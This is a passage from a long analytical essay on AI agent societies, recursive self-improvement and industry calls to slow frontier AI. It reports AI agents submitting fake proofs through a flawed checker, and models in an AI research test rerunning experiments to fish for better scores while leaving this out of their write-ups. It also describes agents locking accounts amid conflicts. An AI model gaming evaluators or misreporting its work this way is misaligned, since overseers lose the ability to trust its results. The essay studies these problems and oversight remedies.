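| Converts | 5% | Refused to cheat at first, then did so |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Fourteen agents were enough to corrupt almost half of the problem set. Most of the agents that knew about the cheating opposed it, by 24 to 14, but their opposition did not change the result.

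One agent that switched to cheating wrote that the threat of zero credit "now appears to be a bluff", after it had seen others cheat without consequences. Another tried to compete honestly but switched when cheaters took the problems it was working on. Every problem went to the first agent to submit, so each fake proof left honest agents with fewer problems to solve, and they would have lost more while waiting for the organizers to act.

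The whistleblowers policed the group without being asked. One audited the library and told three others that the proofs in it were fake. Another confirmed the flaw in a private test but declined to use it, then posted a public warning, filed a bug report and left the conference. Some announced a boycott or demanded that the organizers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several whistleblowers and some of the converts also proposed better checks.

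Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run. The agents could not remove a fake proof from the library or penalize the agent that submitted it. A boycott was unlikely to work either, because an agent that stopped competing left more of the problems to the cheaters. Paglieri and colleagues concluded that this was "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that enough agents recognized the cheating as wrong but had no effective way to stop it.

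### What one simulated conference can and cannot show

The experiment shows that cheating can take over a group quickly even when most members don't cheat and all have instructions not to. It also shows that copies of a model don't always behave alike. These agents ran on the same model but split into four groups, presumably because of their personas, chance and what each one saw. The converts changed their behavior after reading about other agents' success, so a developer who had tested one copy in isolation would not have learned how it would behave in that situation.

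The percentages are much less informative. The 62% of agents that never noticed did not have to decide whether to cheat, so their behavior is not evidence of honesty. Of the 38 agents that did know, 14 (37%) cheated, and more might have started if the problems had not run out.

The split into cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared again in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But those runs used the same model and much the same conference. Other models might cheat more or less often, and so might agents in a company, where tasks last for months and managers sometimes read complaints. The conference also rewarded speed unusually heavily by giving each problem to the first agent to claim it. One agent guessed that the researchers had included the open problems as a test, and agents may behave differently when they suspect a test.

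Giving whistleblowers more power is also an unproven remedy. Genewein and colleagues report the case study's view that whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish cheaters or call in the experimenters. That is plausible, but whistleblowers had neither power in the runs that the press described. A convincing test would compare otherwise identical groups with and without these powers.

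### Institutions for AI agents

Paglieri and colleagues argue against relying on better checkers alone, because agents looking for flaws can work faster and more persistently than the people fixing them. They treat the library as a commons, a shared resource that any user can spoil. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that successfully manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems tend to have penalties that grow with repeated offenses, accepted ways to settle disputes, and rules that members can help change.

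In the experiment, such institutions might have let a trusted reviewer quarantine suspicious proofs and return the problems to the pool. Even delaying final credit would have helped by giving the auditors time and the converts less reason to hurry.

Cutting off communication is a simpler alternative, and it would have slowed the spread because each agent would have had to find the flaw itself. But the whistleblowers discovered the fraud through the same library that spread it and used the same message channels to warn others. The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that agents may build their own channels, which are harder for people to watch.

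Letting agents punish each other also creates risks. Genewein and colleagues say AI whistleblowers and referees would need protection against collusion and persuasion cascades, because a manipulated group could punish honest members. In Anthropic's tests of agents with conflicting goals, more capable agents sometimes made the conflict worse by locking accounts or shutting down processes before they had worked out its cause. Enforcement powers would therefore need limits, and probably a person who can reverse a decision.

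Researchers at Google DeepMind had been proposing institutions for AI agents for a year before the experiment. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent markets by whether someone planned them and how separate they are from the human economy. They expect current trends to produce a vast, unplanned market with few barriers between it and the human economy. It could coordinate work on an unprecedented scale, but a crash among agents could then spread to people's livelihoods, and inequality could grow. They consider auctions to share resources fairly and "mission economies" to direct agents toward a common goal.

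In *Distributional AGI Safety*, published in December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues apply similar ideas to the arrival of AGI. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, and that safety tests of individual models could miss it. They propose markets for agents that are partly or wholly sealed off from the outside world, with audits, reputations and human oversight.

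A sealed market limits how far the damage can spread, while Ostrom's kind of institution tries to stop it inside the group. Sealing would not have saved the 34 problems, because the cheating happened entirely within a closed simulation. Reputations and audits might have helped if someone had acted on them. Tomašev and Joel Leibo co-wrote both *Virtual Agent Economies* and the paper on the experiment, so the results support a remedy that some of the researchers already favored.

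Others have reached similar conclusions. 冷眸 argues from Anthropic's tests that AI groups will need verifiable identities and reputations, limits on what each agent may do, and fast ways to settle conflicts. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough, because safety will also depend on the world that agents share.

A market may also coordinate badly without any cheating. *When a town of AI agents cannot coordinate* (Neely, 2026) describes a simulated town with an economy of 100 AI agents. When tourist demand rose sharply, businesses earned more, but wages barely moved and very few menu prices changed. The agents could complete individual transactions, yet the town's economy adjusted poorly. Anyone who plans to use prices to govern AI agents should first check that the agents respond to them.

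Bratton and colleagues are more hopeful about societies of agents. They note that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social, and they expect the next leap in intelligence to be social too. But they also say people must learn to govern these networks. Their analogy supports that caution, because a multicellular body survives by suppressing cells that multiply at the expense of the rest, and cancer results when this fails. Such defenses took a very long time to evolve. The agents in the experiment went through all 71 problems, honestly and then dishonestly, in 85 minutes, so their designers would have needed to build the defenses in advance.

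## AI that improves AI: speed of progress and the difficulty of checking results

Groups of AI agents could also do AI research, and the models they built would make the next groups better at it. This is recursive self-improvement (RSI), the fourth of Genewein's pathways. The risks are that progress could become too fast for governments and other institutions to follow, and that people could lose the ability to tell whether each new system is better than the last.

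The loop begins with ordinary research, in which someone picks a question, proposes a change to how a model works or learns, writes the code, runs an experiment and decides whether to keep the change. The changes that are kept go into the next model. If that model can take over some of these steps, the next round goes faster or covers more ideas, and the resulting model can take over more of the steps.

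According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, agents at AI companies already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI notes that "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) often means improvement that needs no human intervention. Genewein and colleagues use the term for any process in which AI helps to develop better AI, so by their definition weak forms of RSI have arguably begun. An executive who credits RSI for a new model could be using either definition.

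### Three kinds of self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of RSI and compare each to a way in which humans became more capable.

"Genetic" recursive self-improvement (RSI) changes an AI system's design, including its code, its training method and the chips it runs on. Like genes, the design determines how intelligent the system could become with ideal data and enough computing power. Human genes change slowly, but an AI can edit code quickly and precisely, so Genewein and colleagues think genetic improvement could matter much more for AI than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Early examples include automated searches for better network designs, AI-assisted chip design, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs and an automatic test selects the best.

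"Memetic" RSI improves the stock of knowledge without changing the AI's design, much as human culture does for people. An AI uses computing power to produce a proof, a software tool or a page of notes, and later systems can use the result without repeating the work. The clearest example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure looked ahead from those suggestions and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. AlphaZero then trained the network to imitate the search, which made the next search better. Repeating this many times made it superhuman at all three games without any change to its design.

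Language models may already improve in a similar way. A model can work on a hard question for a long time, and its developer can then train a successor to give the good answers directly. The developer has to select those answers carefully, because models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to stop improving or get worse.

"Cooperative" RSI comes from the division of labor. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every physics book at hand. When agents specialize, they use fewer resources, and the group can use the savings to add agents and specialize further. This reinvestment distinguishes cooperative RSI from simply adding agents. Cooperative RSI is the most speculative of the three, since today's agents specialize so little.

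### The growth equation

A simple equation shows why forecasts of RSI differ so much:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε)

Here A is how capable AI is at research, t is time, and c sets the initial speed. The exponent ε describes whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. At ε = 0 the two effects cancel out and A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Below zero, A keeps growing but the percentage falls. Above zero the percentage rises as A rises, which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth, and A becomes infinite at a definite date. If A starts at 1, that date is

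t* = 1/(ε · c).

The table assumes that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every year if the rate stayed constant.

| ε | A after one year | A after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 20 |
| −0.1 | 1.95 | 190 |
| 0 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 135,000 (infinite after 14.4 years) |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | Infinite after 2.9 years |

The rows for −0.1 and 0.1 differ by only 5% after one year, too little to measure reliably, but by a factor of about 700 after ten years. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe a race between forces that speed up research and forces that slow it down, and say the gap between them is hard to measure early on, when a forecast would be most useful. They would like researchers to find scaling laws for RSI that could predict from early data where a loop will level off.

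No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before t*. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape well before then, but nobody knows at what level. A bend at ten times today's research ability may look like a few good years for the AI industry, but avoiding a singularity would not be very reassuring if the curve bent only at a million times.

### What speeds the loop up and what slows it down

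It helps to split ε into two parts. Suppose that progress rises with the amount of research labor to the power λ, and that ideas get harder to find in proportion to A^β. If AI does the research and the supply of labor grows in step with A, then

ε = λ − β.

Growth is hyperbolic if extra labor speeds research up more than rising difficulty slows it down. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) frame this as whether the returns to software research, which are λ/β in this notation, are greater than one.

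The history of computer chips gives some idea of β. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. At the June report's rate of 1.5× a year, four decades of progress made computing about 11 million times cheaper, so each doubling of computing per dollar needed only about 13% more researchers than the one before. If the chips had been the researchers, and nothing else had been scarce, progress would have kept accelerating.

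Factories and money were also scarce, and research on AI may get harder more quickly than research on chips. Still, AI would make it much easier to expand the research workforce. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a lab could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues note that the tenfold figure includes growth in hardware spending. Without that growth, the same increase would take about two years, still much faster than training people.

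λ could turn out to be low if artificial researchers spend their time waiting. They would have to run larger and larger experiments, and thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner. If a new model takes three months to train, a lab can complete at most four generations a year one after another, however clever its researchers are. Better researchers can partly compensate by choosing experiments well, so that they need fewer of them. Experiments on hardware or in the physical world are harder to avoid.

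The "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the June report, could also slow progress. Current models learn from human writing, which already contains concepts such as force and causality. They may be very good at combining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity. If AI has to discover new concepts to go further, it will also have to test them against the physical world, which would slow the loop of AI improving AI to the pace of laboratory science.

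No one has run that experiment at scale, and Lerchner's underlying argument, that only an experiencing agent can connect symbols to reality, is a contested philosophical claim. The 2026 mathematical proofs are evidence against the barrier only to the extent that they needed new concepts rather than new combinations of old ones. The barrier also seems less relevant to the early stages of RSI. Faster training code, better data and cheaper chips can all come from known ideas, so the loop could make a lot of progress before it needed a new one. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of agents might reach ASI even if no single agent gets past the barrier.

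### Progress too fast for institutions

Testing a system for safety, drafting a law and training an inspector all take time, and these delays do more damage when progress accelerates. In the table's ε = 0.5 case, A would grow about 1.5-fold during a six-month safety evaluation that began at the outset, but more than fivefold during one that began two years later. Even if the evaluators did excellent work, their second report would describe a system that the lab had long since replaced.

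AISI warns that automated research could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. It could also lead to earlier development of abilities with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as those needed for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Defenders would have less time to repair software or build up medical defenses before attackers gained access to these abilities.

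None of this requires hyperbolic growth. Institutions already struggle with exponential growth, and if the speed of progress doubled just once, developers would have half as long to finish every safeguard they had planned to have ready before AI reached a certain level of capability. This is partly why AI companies, including Google DeepMind, set thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research as well as its ability to help with weapons.

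An acceleration also gives little warning. As with software releases, the steps that people still do slow the whole process, and that limit disappears once AI can do them too. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up progress more than automating all the earlier ones, so a government that judged the danger by the speed-up so far would probably underestimate it.

### The evaluation problem

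AlphaZero could improve without human help because the rules of Go determine who has won. Checking the result takes little compute, and the answer is exact and correct even when no person understands the moves. No comparable rule determines whether a change has made an AI more intelligent in general, let alone more honest, so someone has to build a test, and the self-improvement loop will improve whatever that test measures.

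Gigazine reports that Genewein wants evaluation methods that keep pace with superhuman output. According to the June report, these methods would have to give frequent numerical feedback, measure general intelligence rather than a set of separate tasks, and work beyond the level at which people can judge the answers. They would also have to check for safety and alignment and scale up as rapidly as the AI they measure. No existing method does all of this, and AI systems are reaching the top scores on new benchmarks faster than before.

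A small flaw in a checker becomes more serious as AI produces more work. Suppose a checker accepts every good result and one in every 1,000 bad ones. If a team submits 100 results and half are good, the checker will pass the 50 good ones and probably none of the bad ones. If AI agents instead submit a million results, of which 100 are good, the checker will pass those 100 along with about 1,000 bad ones. About ten out of every eleven accepted results will then be wrong, even though the checker is as accurate as before.

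This example assumes that the bad results get through by chance. Agents under pressure to score well may look for the flaw, as some did in the simulated mathematics conference. Genewein and colleagues think such incidents have a common pattern. An operator gives a group of agents a goal, an automatic evaluator and a lot of computing power. When the usual approaches fail, the agents try unusual ones, which the evaluator mostly fails to detect because its designers did not anticipate them. Some of these approaches may be creative solutions, but others may be dangerous.

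In a self-improvement loop, each round builds on the results of the last. A model that learned from 1,000 false successes would be better at producing them, and it might then help write the next test. Errors in a model's values could carry over in the same way. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving the values its developers intended, the chance that ten generations in a row would do so would be only about 60%. A fast loop could produce ten generations before anyone had finished examining the first.

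Genewein and colleagues discuss two ways to build better evaluations. One is to automate the tests, for example by having AI systems compete against each other or having one system set problems for another. This can produce new tests very quickly, but it is unclear how a practical set of them could measure general intelligence. The other is to reward progress on open-ended goals that demand general ability, such as scientific discovery. Feedback on those goals is rare, so the improvement loop would be slow and its progress noisy.

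The essay also mentions two methods that keep each step checkable. Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, breaks a hard task into parts that weaker models can handle, and uses the combined result to train a stronger model. It should work when mistakes are visible in the parts, but a flawed research plan can consist of steps that each look sensible. Formal verification proves mathematically that software meets its specification. An AI could use it to repair its own critical code safely if someone can write down what the code should do, but nobody knows how to write such a specification for good judgment.

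The difficulty of checking results could also slow recursive self-improvement. A cautious lab would pause when it could no longer check its results, and a lab that carried on might find that its models were improving only on the tests. The dangerous case is when the tests are reliable enough to guide further gains in capability but miss other changes in the models.

### Can AI do AI research yet?

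Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could make a real discovery about how to train AI. At Epoch AI, they gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialized chips, without internet access, and asked them for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

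Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying older methods. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for this. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. This is an easy way to deceive an evaluator. If chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat its true average by about 1.5 points, and the best of 100 by about 2.5. Owen and Bye could correct for this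 because they had only two submissions to study, but a lab with 10,000 would need an automatic way to do it.

Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the human technique, without acknowledging that it had done so. Even models that recalled the paper or were given its text failed to match the original result, so implementing a known idea was also a bottleneck.

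The test covers only one technique, taken from a successful paper, while most ideas that human researchers try also fail. An AI that did as well as a typical researcher does in a typical month might still have scored close to zero. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article based on two case studies, criticizes other benchmarks for the opposite reason. Many of them show agents making progress, but on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, unlike much of AI research.

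### Is AI progress already speeding up?

AI could speed up research a great deal without completing a whole project alone. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated this speedup at Anthropic with unusually deep access and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes them. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

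Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Assuming that it compounds is the same as assuming that ε is above zero, which a single doubling in speed is not enough to establish.

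Later in November, OpenAI published data that seemed to show a much sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. After only the first stage of training, each model was scored on how well it predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of its training data. The score, log-perplexity (lower is better), fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%.

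The change is surprising because scaling laws usually show diminishing returns, so the curve should flatten if computing power grows steadily. But the steeper part covers only about nine months at one company. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation than RSI. OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for two years, then released the gains from two years of research all at once around March 2026. Larger training runs followed quickly because the computing power was already available. On this account, people made most of the progress, and the curve is steep because OpenAI was catching up. gw presents this as the explanation that others must improve on, not as an established fact, which seems right.

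Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into more useful AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. He also argues that AI companies must avoid RSI without human oversight while they remain uncertain about alignment. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item written by AI and reviewed by a human, reports that two broad capability indices do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss data. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output to work through a problem.

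The most direct claim about recursive self-improvement (RSI) comes from Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August. He told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November that RSI was a major factor in the recent gains of Google's Gemini models. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. This is the weak form of RSI, in which scientists are still involved. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also said some human oversight would remain, to prevent systems that surpass people from getting out of control.

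Kavukcuoglu knows far more about Gemini's development than outsiders do, but he has a commercial reason to present his lab as ahead. The pace of releases is weak support for his claim. Google launched four Gemini models within a few months, but they partly serve different purposes. Carbon is for difficult problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen is for speed, and Neon is a compromise between them. A company can release more models by offering more versions, without making faster progress. To test the claim, outsiders would need to know how much progress the lab's researchers make with and without AI, using the same computing power.

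### The skeptical case and the reply

The philosopher David Thorstad is one of the main critics of the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. Genewein and colleagues cite his 2024 work when they concede that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, and ε has to stay above zero through all of them. Early doublings may be easy because AI is fixing inefficiencies that people had no time to fix. Later ones have to come from harder ideas and larger experiments, so the first doubling provides little evidence about the twentieth.

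AI progress so far looks more like a series of steps than a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a hyperbolic one, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the measures showed acceleration, and these were best described by two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast. The speedup looks like the effect of one important invention.

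Reasoning models may explain the speed-up at Anthropic. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. If each company sped up once by about the same amount, Anthropic may have gained the benefits of reasoning models later. This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, although METR had access to internal evidence that is not in the public scores.

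In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who also co-wrote the 2025 analysis of returns to software research, replies to the skeptics and concedes part of their case. He divides the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. He learns less from them about the second, where a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold researchers back. A twofold speed-up without such a shortage rules out the most pessimistic economic models, but the shortage could come later. For the third stage, he sees some evidence of higher returns, because part of the recent progress came from improvements that were easier to find than expected.

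If nostalgebraist is right, the first stage is weaker than METR thinks but the third is stronger, since progress did get faster and something has to explain it. Even so, Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

A straight line on a capability index also doesn't rule out accelerating progress, because equal steps on the index may not mean equal gains in research ability. If each step doubled the amount of useful research that AI could do, a straight line would mean exponential growth in A. Genewein and colleagues reply more broadly to the skeptics that it would be a strong assumption to expect hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers to have a negligible effect on progress. They may be right about this even if Thorstad is right about the singularity, since a feedback loop can be very disruptive and still level off.

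Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. For example, a company could give several research teams the same AI tools but different amounts of computing power, and compare how much they achieve. If the teams with less computing power kept up, a shortage of experiments would seem unlikely to slow RSI much. If they fell far behind, adding millions of artificial researchers would help much less than we might expect from their number.

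## Competition between companies and states, and the prospects for slowing down

According to Gigazine, Genewein ends the essay by arguing that AI could still reach superintelligence even if recursive self-improvement levels off early or any other pathway stalls. The pathways reinforce one another, and if one stalled, companies competing for profit and governments competing for power would shift their effort and money to those that still worked.

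If he is right, an obstacle on one pathway, including a law, may redirect progress toward a different kind of AI more than it delays it. Suppose a lab spends half its resources on ever larger training runs, and a government bans such runs. If those resources then sat idle, the lab would advance at half its former speed. If the lab instead used them to organize groups of agents, and they were 80% as productive there, it would advance at 90% of its former speed.

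### When effort can move, and when it can't

Computing power is the easiest resource to redirect, because a data center that trains models can also run agents or test new algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a lab could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work, or within weeks if it had to install more chips. Staff can move to other work too, but more slowly.

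The first stage of AI training used to take most of the computing power, but later stages such as reinforcement learning have begun to overtake it. This shows that labs can redirect their computing power. But all these stages belong to today's basic method, so the shift is weaker evidence that labs could easily switch to an entirely different one.

A ban on very large training runs might push labs toward new designs or huge groups of agents, whose abilities are harder to predict. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling is the only pathway for which forecasters can fit models to past data. The shift could also make existing safeguards less useful. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, writing for the DeepMind Institute, want developers to preserve people's ability to read an AI's written reasoning and check it for scheming. Labs would lose that safeguard if they turned to models that don't reason in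 words.

Some shifts to a new AI paradigm would be slow. The new paradigm might need analog chips or chips modeled on the brain, and today's data centers would then be of little use.

A limit on total computing power would be much harder to get around, since every pathway needs chips. A lab that ran more agents would have less computing power left for training and experiments. The June report estimates that better algorithms would still raise effective compute by about 3× a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take a little over six years instead of three, and probably longer, since the search for better algorithms also uses chips.

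This points to a tension in Genewein's argument, because the more the pathways reinforce one another, the more the loss of one should hurt the others. Cheaper computing lets labs run more agents, and more agents speed up research, so both would suffer if growth in computing stopped. Labs can redirect more effort when they run short of training text than when they run short of chips, because they can still use their chips for other work. Regulators who want to slow AI down would therefore do better to limit something every pathway needs, or to regulate what a system can do, than to restrict one method.

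### Deliberate slowing in the June report

Genewein and colleagues discuss a deliberate slowdown as the last of their seven frictions. They expect accidents, public anger and regulation to feed into one another. They cite opinion research that found strong support for regulating AI, even when the questions presented regulation as slowing the benefits. They infer that people would give up some progress for safety after a conspicuous harm. A large accident or a credible near miss could make further scaling politically, legally or commercially infeasible while it was still technically possible. Job losses could add to the pressure to slow down.

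Some tools for a slowdown already exist or are in development, including licensing thresholds based on computing power, compulsory tests before release, and incident reporting. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that governments could cap the rate of AI progress directly or intervene on individual pathways. But the essay's closing argument implies that labs could partly get around a rule about a single pathway. Opponents of a cap reply that it would delay advances in medicine, climate science and productivity, and that the delay could itself destabilize societies.

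The forces against a slowdown are mostly international. If one country restricts AI development, companies may move the work to a country with weaker rules. Genewein and colleagues also cite co-author Allan Dafoe's idea of "military–economic adaptationism". States that adopt technologies that make them richer and stronger tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse them tend to lose influence or disappear. Over time, rivalry favors such technologies whether or not they are good for people, even if no leader wants that result. The report calls aligned international governance "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target".

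Dafoe's idea explains long stretches of history better than it predicts the next few years, because a few years of cautious technology policy rarely make a state disappear. In the short run, leaders' choices depend on whether they believe slowing down would make them lose their position. They could change their minds if their rivals also slowed down and could prove it.

The United States has shown that it can restrain its own companies quickly. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the Trump administration used an export-control order in June to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Both cases concerned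 access to finished models, which is easier to control than the pace of research inside a lab.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" and showed that Washington needed something more durable than improvised orders. On 14 July 2026, while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, he published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which the DeepMind Institute later republished. It describes AI developers as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and says that advances are outpacing people's understanding of the technology. Genewein uses the same race to explain why progress would probably continue past an obstacle, while Hassabis treats it as a reason to build an institution that could slow developers down.

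The institution would be a US standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, and independent members would hold a majority on the board. The body would choose benchmarks and count any model above certain scores as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

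This design handles shifts of effort between pathways well, because a model counts as Frontier-class based on its scores, whether the developer achieved them through scaling, a new paradigm or automated research. The rules would also cover foreign and open models. However, they would exempt every model below the threshold, so progress through agent coordination could go untested unless the body also tested groups of exempt models.

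Testing before release also comes too late for some of the risks of recursive self-improvement. A lab can use a new model for its own research months before selling it, and a 30-day review would not affect that earlier use.

As a stronger measure, Hassabis's plan would let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough. He doesn't specify what would trigger this or how the body would enforce it. The power to keep a model off the US market would not help much, since a lab could keep developing a model it had no immediate plans to sell. The plan would also start in the US alone, and Hassabis hopes that other governments will then agree on shared standards. This is less ambitious than the worldwide governance questioned in the June report, and the US could begin without waiting for other countries.

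### The calls to slow down

Pressure for a slowdown had been growing inside the companies. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that alignment research and society could keep up. Jack Clark, a co-founder, compared the company's situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. The statement singled out the risk of AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the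 signatories, told Fortune that they "don't want a pause".

By early September, some senior people were going further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. A few days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel).

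In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that investment in safety is no longer enough, and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He expects progress to seem fast even then. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, summarizes Amodei's plan and the responses to it. Amodei wanted leading labs to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate the labs and try to work with authoritarian governments, though he acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

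Hassabis said the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei, and Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips and would probably lose business in a slowdown, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

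Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' problem in terms of game theory. In a simple example, two labs each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Each lab is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2. To avoid this outcome, they need someone who can penalize a lab that races.

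But the payoffs may be different if a reckless race also endangers the winner. If the lab that races alone gets only 2.5, for example, each lab would prefer to slow down as long as the other did, and the main obstacle would be distrust. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis talk as though they were in this second situation. Inspections could help a lot there, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting evaluators in, which demands more of them than a supportive post on social media. Zuckerberg and Huang do not seem to think the danger is large enough to change the payoffs. A deal among only the companies whose leaders do think so would leave out at least one large competitor.

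### A two-week speed limit

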